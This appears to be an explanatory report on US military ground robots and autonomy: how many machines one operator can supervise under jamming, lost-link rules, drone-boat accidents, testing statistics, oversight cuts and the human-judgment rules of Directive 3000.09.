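In the best American trials, one operator has supervised several machines. Bell's brigade had one operator flying five drones in May 2026. In mid-October the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested four ground robots at Fort Knox, Kentucky. An operator received a tip about a simulated enemy and sent the group to look. One robot scouted ahead, and the other three waited before moving up to support it. The robots handled all the driving and detection, but a person had to approve any shot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous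 war robots*. The article doesn't report how often the operator had to step in or whether anyone jammed the robots, and both would affect how many more machines the operator could have managed.

Mixed teams are harder because the crewed units have to change their habits too. The platoon at Fort Moore sent its robots ahead to draw the enemy's first fire, but the riflemen behind them often started shooting before the robots had drawn it. The platoon's radios, drones and robots could also jam one another unless planners assigned frequencies carefully.

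Mission command is the Army's method of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The Army bases it on competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission-type orders, disciplined initiative and accepting risk, according to War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025). Disciplined initiative means departing from a plan that no longer serves the commander's intent.

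Bunker (2020), in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, argues that mission command is only for humans commanding humans. He writes that machines feel no fear or camaraderie and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. He is right that a robot can't be a partner in mutual trust. But a commander could still give a machine a purpose and some limits instead of a route, which is most of what Gibbs's office wants from mission autonomy. Bunker's objection is more serious for disciplined initiative, because a commander who lets a captain depart from orders relies on the captain's judgment of what matters.

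At Fort Polk, Bell had to get used to companies staying off the radio for four to eight hours so that the enemy could not locate them. He could do without contact because their captains knew what he wanted, but a robot that needs help every few minutes can't go hours without radio contact.

### How many machines can one person handle?

Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate the number with a formula called fan-out:

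machines per operator = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long an operator needs to get it working properly again. Suppose a supply robot drives for 240 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. While that robot drives, the operator has time to help eight others, so one person can run nine robots.

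Now suppose the enemy starts jamming. The robot needs help every 45 seconds, and each problem takes 60 seconds to fix because the video keeps freezing. The answer falls to 1.75 machines. The table uses these invented figures and some variations on them.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Machines per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good link | 240 seconds | 30 seconds | 9 |
| Good link, plus 10 seconds to work out what each robot is doing | 240 seconds | 40 seconds | 7 |
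| Jamming | 45 seconds | 60 seconds | 1.75 |
| Jamming, with controls that halve the interaction time | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 2.5 |
| Jamming, with onboard software that quadruples the neglect time | 180 seconds | 60 seconds | 4 |

One operator can manage far fewer robots under jamming because they need help more often and each problem takes longer to fix. Shellfire and broken ground have a similar effect. An operator who still has nine robots can keep only 1.75 of them busy on average, so about seven stand still in the open. Keeping all nine moving would take six operators.

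Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula applies only when problems arrive one at a time. A jammer can cut off all nine robots at once. If each takes a minute to fix, the last one waits eight minutes, and the first few have stopped again by then. In a breach, the smoke screen may also have thinned.

Ukrainian experience suggests that the number of robots one person can run varies widely. The evacuation robot whose link dropped every five metres lost it about every 26 seconds on average, so it needed an operator's full attention. The Lava regiment's supply robot needed an operator for only 1.4 of its 20 kilometres. If it moved at the same speed throughout and nobody had to watch it between problems, one person could run 14 such robots, at least on a route that another robot had already scanned.

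Fan-out also measures only time, and an operator may have enough time to answer every robot without understanding the overall situation. *FleetScape* (2026) tested pilots supervising simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones, with disruptions to satellite navigation. Researchers froze the simulation at intervals to test what the pilots knew. Awareness of the mission showed no consistent trend as the fleet grew, and results varied with whether the questions tested what pilots had noticed, what they understood, or what they expected to happen next.

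An army could plan its staffing around the good-link figure and accept that robots will stand idle under attack, or plan around the jammed figure and give up most of the labour savings. A compromise would be to train other soldiers in the unit to take over robots in an emergency. Young and Winstead report that soldiers became proficient with all the platoon's robots and drones in a week and mastered them in about two, so the training seems feasible. But those soldiers will probably have the least time to spare during an emergency.

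### What the Army Research Laboratory measured

The Army Research Laboratory study published on 30 September 2026 used a two-week simulation with 13 soldiers to test a mixed team. The team had one crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, a future helicopter-type aircraft and a shared supply of launched effects. People controlled the opposing force. According to Military Times, the team adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate, and the workload its members reported stayed stable as the missions became more complex.

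That is good evidence that soldiers can work in such a team without being overwhelmed. It doesn't show that one person can direct many machines, since 13 soldiers shared two robotic vehicles, an aircraft and some launched effects. If the soldiers also improved with practice over the two weeks while the missions got harder, the two effects could have cancelled out, and a newly formed team might struggle with the later missions.

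Reported workload is also a limited measure. At Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, Army researchers had soldiers try eight controllers for ground robots in a simulator. Some soldiers preferred one controller but performed better with another, according to EIN Presswire's *Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory serves as bridge between Soldier and system*. Similarly, a team can report a comfortable workload while missing things. To detect this, researchers would need to count the enemy vehicles the team failed to notice or time how long its robots waited for orders.

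The use of a simulator may matter less than expected. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found no significant difference in trust, workload or awareness between people who worked with robots virtually and those who did so physically. The study was small, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and it did not recreate combat. It also found no significant link between workload and performance in either setting, which is another reason to interpret the 13 soldiers' stable workload cautiously.

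Another study by the laboratory, on reconnaissance and screening by autonomous machines, identified four subjects that need more research: trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and mental load. These are closely connected in a screening mission, where the robots' job is to warn of an attack. A soldier who doesn't trust a robot's report will check it, which adds to the mental load, and can't check it if the link is down. Without a shared understanding of the mission, the robot may report every passing truck or fail to report an important one.

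The two studies are compatible. A team can keep its workload stable in one set of simulated missions while the laboratory still doesn't know how mental load will grow with more robots or worse communications.

### Turning intent into tasks

Most autonomous systems still need a person to write a rigid mission plan and can't change their tasks when the mission changes, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The article proposes giving machines a version of the commander's intent. AI software would turn that intent into tasks a machine can carry out, and could revise the tasks when jamming cuts the machine off from headquarters.

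In the earlier example of opening a lane for the tank company before dawn, the software first has to extract a place, a deadline and a test of success, such as a proofed and marked lane, from the order. It then lists the jobs and works out which depend on others. For example, the charge can't go in until the smoke is up, and the smoke is wasted if the scouts haven't found the mines. Next it assigns each job to a machine with the right payload, enough battery and a safe route. It compares sensor reports with its predictions to determine when to reassign jobs.

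The Army is working on turning a person's words into tasks for machines. In August 2026 the Army Research Laboratory showed technologies that let soldiers direct air and ground robots in plain language, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. A month earlier, the laboratory tried an experimental planning tool called COA-GPT at Fort Irwin. The tool lets leaders show what they want by drawing on a shared map, which is often clearer than a sentence. Its manager, Amar Marathe, still called communicating intent to machines a major scientific hurdle (DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*).

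### Where intent gets lost

Commanders leave much unsaid in their orders. They don't tell an experienced platoon leader, for example, to avoid driving past the hidden mortar section or to save some smoke in case the first lane fails. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) observes that the best staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time. Software starts without that knowledge, so it may satisfy every condition in the order and still take the shortest route, past the mortars.

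Orders can also become outdated. Suppose another brigade finds an undefended crossing at 3 a.m. and the tank company heads there instead. A platoon leader who hears this on the radio will probably stop and ask whether anyone still needs the lane. Software with only a list of tasks will keep sending robots into the minefield. Adding the purpose to the order helps only if the software can check whether that purpose still applies, for example by tracking the tank company, and jamming may have cut off that information too.

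Conflicting goals cause mistakes that are harder to notice, because the software has to give each goal a numerical weight. Suppose dawn is at 5.15 and the planner compares two ways of opening the lane. The fast plan finishes at 4.50 and is expected to lose three robots, while the careful plan finishes at 5.20 and is expected to lose one. If someone has set the software to count each lost robot as 20 minutes' delay, the fast plan scores 60 penalty points. The careful plan scores 25, with 20 for the robot and five for finishing five minutes after dawn. The software therefore chooses the careful plan, and the tanks cross in daylight.

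The commander would probably have sacrificed two more robots to prevent that. Making dawn a fixed deadline solves this problem but would be a mistake on a night when a five-minute delay is harmless and the fast plan would use up the last robots. A human subordinate who saw the conflict could call and ask. Software could also ask whenever two plans score closely or a plan breaks one of the commander's conditions, but each question adds interaction time, which reduces the number of machines one person can handle.

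Another danger with several machines is that they may act on different information about the battle. A drone may have detected a gun moving when the robot below has not. Imani and Lan point out in *Communication-as-Control* that such differences are natural in large drone teams and that simple communication methods become inadequate as teams grow. Five machines form 10 pairs that may need to exchange information, and 15 machines form 105. If the link between two robots fails, each may act as if the other is covering the flank.

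In armies, a subordinate who receives an order explains the plan back to the commander before starting. Software could help with all of these problems by similarly showing its tasks, routes, limits and how much weight it gives to losing a robot. The commander would see the route past the mortars on the map and could rule it out. This won't reveal a limit that is missing from the software if the commander hasn't thought of it either. It also takes time, but a few minutes' delay before a breach usually does less harm than the same delay during one.

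### Language models on a brigade staff

Bell's experience at Fort Polk suggests that software already does some parts of planning well. Drones sent his brigade more than 25,000 reports in ten days, or roughly one every 35 seconds. Each staff section trained a language model on Army doctrine and the section's own procedures, and the intelligence section used its model to sort the reports.

In the roundtable transcript published by Wright, Bell said the models also helped analyse the mission and write orders. His staff could send out a first warning order less than half an hour after hearing from the division, and the order for the defence was ready 72 hours early. The staff used some of the time it saved to wargame its plans, for a little over four hours on average.

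But Bell did not use language models for two jobs. He wrote the commander's intent himself because it was his responsibility. His staff drew up the courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses between, because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The staff did use a model to look for weaknesses in plans that people had written.

This was one commander's judgment, and he did not describe a test in which people and models planned the same attack. He also gave no figure for how many important reports the software missed or misread. Sorting errors would be hard to spot because few people would read the reports it ranked low.

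COA-GPT is meant to do the job Bell kept for his staff. The laboratory says it could cut planning from hours or days to seconds, and unlike a general chatbot it has map graphics and input from military planners. It may therefore avoid some of the faults Bell saw, but DVIDS reports no results on the quality of its plans. The Army could test this by having experienced officers fight plans from COA-GPT and from a human staff against the same opponent in a wargame, without knowing which source produced each plan.

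For now, writing orders faster is a smaller achievement than commanding machines by intent. A person reads a brigade order before acting on it and may notice that a route crosses a cliff. If software sends its plan straight to robots, nobody checks it first unless the commander has set aside time for that.

### When the link fails

Before a robot leaves, somebody has to decide what it will do if it loses contact.

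| Rule | Where it makes sense | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A heavy truck near civilians | A robot in the lane blocks the vehicles behind it |
| Return | A scout carrying pictures nobody has received | It leads the enemy to its operators |
| Continue | A supply run on a familiar route | It carries out an order the commander has cancelled |
| Continue without using force | An armed robot on watch | It can't protect the troops who rely on its gun |

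Machines in a breach need different rules for a lost link. The scouts should probably keep looking for mines, since they do little harm if the plan has changed. The robot carrying the explosive charge could move into position but not fire it, because friendly troops may have entered the lane since the last message. An armed robot guarding the flank could keep watching and store what it sees until the link returns.

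The rule also has to distinguish a brief dropout from a lasting loss of link. The link dropped about 340 times in 1.7 kilometres during the Ukrainian evacuation, so a robot that turned back each time would never have completed it. A sensible sequence might be to carry on for half a minute, drive to the nearest cover, wait there for a set time and then return. If the robots always turn back when they lose the link, the enemy can stop a breach with a jammer alone, so a commander may want some of them to continue even at greater risk.

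Actions that can't be undone should have a stricter rule. The software could fire a line charge only if it had received a fresh go-ahead in the previous, say, two minutes. Jamming might then stop the breach, but the charge would not go off under friendly soldiers after the breach had been cancelled. A longer time limit would make the plan harder to jam but raise the risk of acting on an outdated order, so commanders would have to choose the limit for each operation.

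Bell's brigade already lets some drones continue an attack after losing contact with the operator. Its small attack drones used to lose contact when they flew behind a tree line, so the division added guidance that locks on to a target the operator has picked and flies the drone the last stretch on its own. The operator picks the target only moments before the strike, so the situation has little time to change. A robot that kept looking for new targets after an hour without contact would be relying on a much older decision.

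The cheapest remedy is often to maintain the link. Young and Winstead found that a drone overhead could relay signals and let ground robots work farther from their operators, and they recommended giving a platoon an extra drone just for that. But the drone becomes a target, and if the enemy shoots it down, several robots may lose contact at once.

### Who answers for the machine?

The commander decides how much freedom a machine gets. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* describes a range from searching an area for the enemy to finding and destroying targets in a place with no civilians. In every case, "all responsibility for the mission remains with the commander". This is a good rule for deciding who must explain what happened, but it doesn't identify what went wrong.

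Suppose a supply robot takes a short cut through a neighbouring unit's area at night, and the soldiers there fire on it, giving away their position. If the commander never set a boundary, the mistake is in the order. If the staff entered a boundary and the software ignored it, the fault lies with the developers or with whoever accepted the software for use. If the operator saw a warning but was busy freeing another robot, the unit may have given one person too many machines.

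A unit can tell these cases apart only if it has recorded the order as typed, the tasks the software produced, each later change, the state of the link, and the software version. The version matters because an update could change how the software turns the same order into tasks, and a commander who trained on an earlier version may not know that.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, proposes similar habits for approving targets that AI recommends. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each item aloud. Riskier strikes would need approval from a second person with authority, and units would keep a record for review. The article argues that such procedures are urgent because published Australian doctrine has no settled standard for what a commander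 must do with an AI recommendation, even when the commander has only 90 seconds to decide.

The article bases the commander's duty on Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which deal with preventing and punishing violations by people under a commander's control. These provisions are hard to apply to a robot, since nobody can discipline it. A commander can still withdraw the robot, narrow its task or report the fault, and would have little excuse for sending it out unchanged after it had once failed to stay within a boundary.

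*Synthesized Command & Control*, a proposal published by the National Defense University, would build the commander's intent and limits into the software instead of relying on people to intervene from time to time. The limits would still apply when the link was down or the operator was busy, an advantage over having one supervisor watch nine robots. But someone has to write the limits in advance, and they cover only the situations that person foresaw. The more a unit relies on them, the more of the commander's work moves to the staff officers and programmers who prepare them, so those people would have to be available to explain their choices after an accident.

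The commander decides how many machines each operator controls. If an operator can handle two robots under jamming and the commander assigns nine, it isn't fair to blame the operator for missing a warning from one of them. A commander who expects jamming should therefore find out in training, with the jammers switched on, how many of the unit's own robots one operator can handle.

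## How do these systems fail, and how are they tested?

Besides jamming and overworked operators, robots can fail because of coding errors, decoys or enemy tampering with the supply chain. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 lists these among many causes of failure, which it defines as any actual or perceived loss of a weapon's intended function. Developers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", so they can't meet the standard by building a weapon that never fires.

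The table sorts failures by where they begin, with invented examples.

| Origin | Breach | Fire mission | Supply run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Smoke hides a strand of wire and a robot drives into it | Software takes a burnt-out tank for a working one | A truck brakes for a cloud of dust |
| Navigation | A line charge goes off 20 metres to one side of the planned lane | A drone misjudges its own position, and so the target's | Ammunition arrives on the wrong hill |
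| Lost or false signals | Jamming strands the robot carrying the charge | False satellite signals shift the target's grid reference | False signals lead a truck towards the enemy |
| Intrusion into the software | An intruder moves the lane on the shared map | An intruder deletes a friendly unit from the map | An intruder copies the delivery schedule |
| Interaction between machines | One drone's smoke blinds the drone looking for mines | Two drones report one gun as two targets | Two trucks each wait for the other to pass |
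| Operator mistake | A soldier arms the wrong robot's charge | An officer approves the previous mission's coordinates | A soldier selects yesterday's destination |

A stranded robot is obvious at once, but nobody may notice that the enemy has copied a delivery schedule until shells land on the delivery point. Spoofing, which means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real, can be worse than jamming because it is also harder to notice. A jammed receiver usually detects that it has lost the satellites, while a truck with a spoofed receiver keeps driving to the wrong place.

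### Accidents with drone boats

Public accident reports on military ground robots are scarce. The US Navy's drone boats, which also combine remote control with self-driving software, are better documented.

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes an accident in June 2025. Crewed boats were towing drone boats out of a Californian marina for a test. The drones' engines were in neutral, and their autonomy software was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea, but on one drone it came on early. The software required the drone to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but the drone was roped to its towboat. It sped off, swerved back and forth and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. The drone then turned towards him. Another captain steered his boat between them,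 and a third crew pulled the man out about three minutes after the drone sped off.

A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode. This mistake was dangerous only because of the design. One remote message could disable the lock, the 80-metre rule made no sense for a boat under tow, and the towboat's captain had no way to take control. The boats have since been given a physical button that blocks such accidental commands and a clearer display of their current mode, but neither lets a person nearby stop the boat. The Army should check whether a person nearby can stop its breaching robots, because soldiers will have to stand beside them to load the charges.

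A month later, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it from the side and vaulted over its deck. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025), the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact. Reuters reporter Jeans quotes a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. This account comes from one anonymous source and doesn't explain why the second boat failed to avoid the first.

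The Pentagon afterwards paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied the software on the boat that caused the capsizing. L3Harris stands by its product and told Manson that the operator on the dock was not its employee. The pause doesn't prove that the software was at fault. The explanation still matters to the Army because it also plans to put one company's driving software on another company's vehicle and control both through a third system.

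In May 2025, boats in a 30-boat Navy test rejected their inputs and shut down to idle, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post based on Wall Street Journal reporting. The boats ran Anduril's Lattice software. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors raised safety warnings in the follow-up report, which also included a complaint that company representatives had misguided the military.

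Reuters reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones failed in Air Force tests in 2025. It is hard to judge the drone's reliability from two failures without knowing the total number of test flights.

### Why spare robots help less than they should

A breach can fail often even when each part of it is reliable. Suppose it depends on six functions: finding the mines, suppressing the defenders, laying smoke, carrying the charge forward, firing it and proofing the lane. If each works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all six succeed with a probability of 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent, so about one breach in four fails.

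One remedy is to send two machines for each function. The chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent, so each function works 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole breach succeeds about 98.5 per cent of the time.

Machines fail independently if one machine's failure makes another's no more likely. Jamming breaks that assumption. For example, if the enemy jams a shared network on one mission in five, every machine that depends on it stops on those missions.

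| Machines per function | Success without jamming | Success with jamming on one mission in five |
|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 59% |
| Two | 98.5% | 79% |
| Three | 99.9% | 80% |

The third machine adds almost nothing, and no number of spares can raise success above 80 per cent. Shared software has the same effect, as it did when the boats idled together in May 2025. A spare is more useful if it fails for different reasons from the machine it backs up. A robot on a fibre-optic cable could back up one on a radio link, and a soldier with a hand-thrown smoke grenade could back up both smoke drones. But a unit that mixes equipment loses some of the simplicity that common software was supposed to bring.

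### What 30 clean trials prove

A proofing robot that misses a mine on 10 per cent of lanes would still complete 30 trial lanes without a miss about 4 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 30 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 9.5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately this limit.

To rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 59 trials without a failure. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, they need 299. If the system fails once in 30 trials, they can rule out only rates above about 15 per cent.

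These figures also hold only if the trials resemble the lanes where the robot will work in war. Thirty runs over the same dry ground in daylight mostly repeat one test. If the Army wants to test the effects of mud, darkness, jamming and buried mines, each either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, so 30 trials cover each about twice. Statisticians handle this with design of experiments, which varies several conditions at once so that every trial gives information about all of them. The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), recommends the method in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

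Simulation can supply many more trials. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same report, calls for a "credible synthetic range" on which developers could connect real hardware and software to simulated battlefields. Such a range would be good for finding rare coding errors, but testers would still have to compare its results with physical trials. If the simulated mud is wrong, for example, the results won't show how a robot handles real mud.

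### Verification, validation and testing with soldiers

Verification checks whether developers built a system to its specification. For example, the rule suggested earlier lets a robot fire its line charge only if it received permission in the past two minutes. Engineers verify this rule by sending permissions of different ages and confirming that the robot refuses the old ones. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need. The rule could work as written and still be useless if the smoke takes three minutes to build up after the order.

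Engineers do most developmental testing, which is meant to find faults while there is time to fix them. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the equipment in conditions as close to combat as possible. The directive requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, against "adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their methods. Testers must also attack the system's software repeatedly and look for unexpected behaviour, such as two machines blocking each other. The trial of the Army's breaching prototypes in early 2027 will be more useful if the soldiers playing the enemy are allowed to jam signals, lay fresh mines and use decoys.

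In a weapons-safety review, reviewers list the accidents in which a weapon could hurt its own side or bystanders, such as a charge going off while soldiers load it, and judge how severe and how likely each one is. Developers then change the design, add a safeguard or ask a senior official to accept the remaining risk. The directive requires this work to follow military standard 882E. The review is separate from operational testing, because a robot that is safe to load can still clear mines badly.

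### Who has the staff and the ranges?

The directive's testing rules for weapons apply whichever purchasing route a service takes. The services run most of the tests, and DOT&E reviews the plans and results of the programmes on its oversight list. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered DOT&E to shrink. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the office's land-warfare section fell from 19 authorised civilian posts to four within a month and had recovered to five by January 2026. The oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year.

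GAO's table shows that the office's civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 and then rose to 45. That is a severe loss, though smaller than the cut of nearly 100 reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO found that the remaining staff had more programmes to cover, sometimes in fields they did not know, and warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

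The Army's robots are the kind of programme that could escape oversight. Test officials told GAO that the services might use the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route for prototypes and early production, to avoid some operational and live-fire testing, though GAO did not report that any service had done so. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but had only 15 of them on its oversight list by February 2026.

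No Army ground robot appears among the programmes in DOT&E's latest annual report or in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2026. One reason is that the Army chose its breaching companies only in July 2026. But nobody outside the Army has yet published an assessment of the robots it wants to field by the end of fiscal year 2028.

Testing is also limited by the available ranges. DOT&E wants sites where many unmanned machines can operate together safely, with enough radio spectrum and the instruments to record what happens. It also wants more jammers, and more kinds of them, to reproduce a crowded battlefield. Without them, testers will tend to measure performance only under the conditions in the left-hand column of the jamming table. The Defense Science Board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) had already called for modern test infrastructure and a trained workforce, so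 the shortage predates the staff cuts.

The Army's new command network complicates the tests further. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with it by the end of fiscal year 2032, DefenseScoop reports. The robots are due four years earlier, so some units may receive them before the network that links them, and a successful trial on the new network won't show that they work on the old one. GAO also criticised the planning for the network because gaps in it could leave soldiers without secure and reliable communications.

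The test office's work has also become harder for outsiders to follow. In August 2026 the Pentagon removed the links to the office's annual reports and oversight lists, citing operational security. POGO, a government accountability group, found the files still on the website on 17 August and published its own copies.

### Updating a robot that has already passed

In its slides, the U.S. Army's Mission Autonomy office promises a "CI/CD pipeline" (continuous integration and continuous delivery) for software updates "at tactical edge". Developers merge small changes often, automated tests check each one, and the new version goes out, in this case to units in the field.

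A safety certificate normally covers a fixed product. If developers change the proofing robot's software after the fifteenth of its 30 clean trials, and the change could affect how it finds mines, only the last 15 trials describe the version that soldiers will use. The highest failure rate that testers can't rule out then rises from about 10 per cent to 18 per cent. A team that updates its software every week may never collect enough trials on any one version.

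Refusing updates is dangerous too, because an enemy who finds a frequency that stops the robots will keep using it until somebody changes the software. Before certain autonomous weapons reach units, the directive therefore requires proof that developers can reprogram them fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

When a system is changed after its first operational tests, the directive requires checks that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. DOT&E can order more testing if an update creates a new "operating state". A breaching robot's states might include parked, driving, armed and fired, and the "state transition matrix" sets out which state can follow which. An update that let the robot go from driving to armed without a soldier's command would change that matrix, and the whole system might have to repeat its operational tests.

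The rule works less well for changes that don't alter the robot's states. For example, an update that improves ditch detection might also make the robot stop for deep wheel ruts. The robot would still be in its driving state, with every safety feature working, but it may halt in the lane that the first vehicles have churned up. Only a trial on churned-up ground would reveal the problem.

Developers could reduce the strain by keeping the functions that can kill somebody in a small, separate program that they rarely change. This program would control arming, firing and emergency stops, and the route-finding software could change weekly but could not override it. The physical button on the drone boats follows the same principle. A unit could also update one robot first, test it on a standard practice lane and keep the old version ready to reinstall. It should avoid taking robots running different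 versions into a breach unless somebody has tested them together, because machines that interpret the same message differently may get in each other's way.

### The counter-drone memorandum and the case for speed

On 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons and sensors. Approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

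The services may not repeat a weapons-safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to a Department of War announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. If testing indicates low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body, ExecutiveGov reports. Requests unanswered for 30 days go to the secretary's office.

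Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, of his counter-drone guidance. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to support the Pentagon's unmanned-systems programmes and help coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now reach the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the change. The corrected copy keeps the push for speed but routes the legal reviews through the task force, whose job is to remove delays.

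The drone threat is the best argument for the memorandum. Reported drone incursions over US military installations rose from 230 to about 420 in a year, according to Breaking Defense (2026), though better detection may explain part of the rise. The Pentagon's inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important bases exposed, as the task force acknowledges in Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*. Repeating a review of identical equipment for the same job also adds cost and reveals little. But this evidence doesn't show how often slow safety reviews, rather than confused policy, left a base undefended.

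The memorandum probably covers the Edda turret that guards the Sandhills trucks against drones, though it doesn't cover breaching or supply robots. If another service has approved an identical turret for a fixed post on a base fence, the safety reviewers should still count the truck mounting as a new use, because on a truck the turret moves, tilts and fires near soldiers on foot. Frequent software updates raise the same question, since a turret with new tracking software no longer has the configuration that passed.

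### The case for slower review

The memorandum shortens the wait for approval but can't shorten the trials. If a turret has passed 30 trials, a legal review has the same evidence about its failure rate whether it takes ten days or ten months. According to the department's announcement, the memorandum authorises no compromise on public or troop safety. The risk is that officials have an incentive to approve, because one who refuses must explain why to a task force that wants the equipment in use, while the published terms don't require a similar explanation from one who approves. Requiring a signed reason for every decision would remove that imbalance.

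The boat accidents are the strongest evidence for slowing down, though they don't show that haste was the cause. The June 2025 capsizing happened less than two months before a deadline to deliver thousands of drones, and Manson writes that the pressure was building. With more time, reviewers might have considered how the 80-metre rule would affect a boat under tow, but they might also have missed the problem. The test did expose the fault before the boats were used in war.

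Reviewers can also catch effects on people outside the programme. According to *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Customs and Border Protection tested a counter-drone system at Fort Bliss, Texas, without coordinating with the civil aviation authority, and the resulting uproar drew in the White House and Congress. In November 2026, federal agencies signed an agreement to counter drones without endangering civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*).

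The amount of review could depend on what happens if the system fails. A passive sensor that misses a drone leaves a base no worse off than before, unless the guards had come to rely on it, and the memorandum sensibly exempts such sensors from extensive review. But a line charge that goes off early can kill the soldiers loading it. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) has announced an evaluation of the task force that covers testing, buying and use. The evaluation could settle part of the argument by comparing how many days each kind of review took with how many faults it found.

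## What human control do US rules require, and which of these robots do they cover?

Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum affects how quickly officials approve a weapon, while Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, governs how much control a person must keep over it. The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets on their own if they meet its standards and, unless an exemption applies, senior officials approve them. Contrary to a common belief, it neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" for every shot.

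The latest version the Pentagon appears to have published dates from January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new text. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it. Until one appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules.

### The human-judgment standard

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". Judgment is broader than manual control. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not steer it or approve each shot.

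Suppose an officer sends a loitering munition to search a valley for enemy tanks. The officer has judged that the valley contains tanks and no civilians, and that the attack is worth making now. The software then picks which tank to attack. Under the directive, the officer's decision can be enough human judgment, depending on the weapon and the conditions in the valley.

Other clauses make the standard more specific by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator before it continues. For example, a munition with 20 minutes to search one valley may not move on to the next when the time runs out, and if jamming prevents it from contacting the operator, it must break off.

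The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the person performs and which the machine performs. They must also show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Each service must certify that its operators have trained to exercise judgment with the weapon, and lawyers must check that it complies with the law of war. The testing duties also support human judgment, because an officer can't sensibly decide whether to launch a weapon without knowing how it behaves against an enemy who adapts.

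### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

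At the first review, the officials examine the design and test plans, including whether the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they look for proof from testing, including proof that trained operators can use the weapon as intended. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. For example, a munition approved for use against tanks in open desert would probably need another review before a unit used it in towns.

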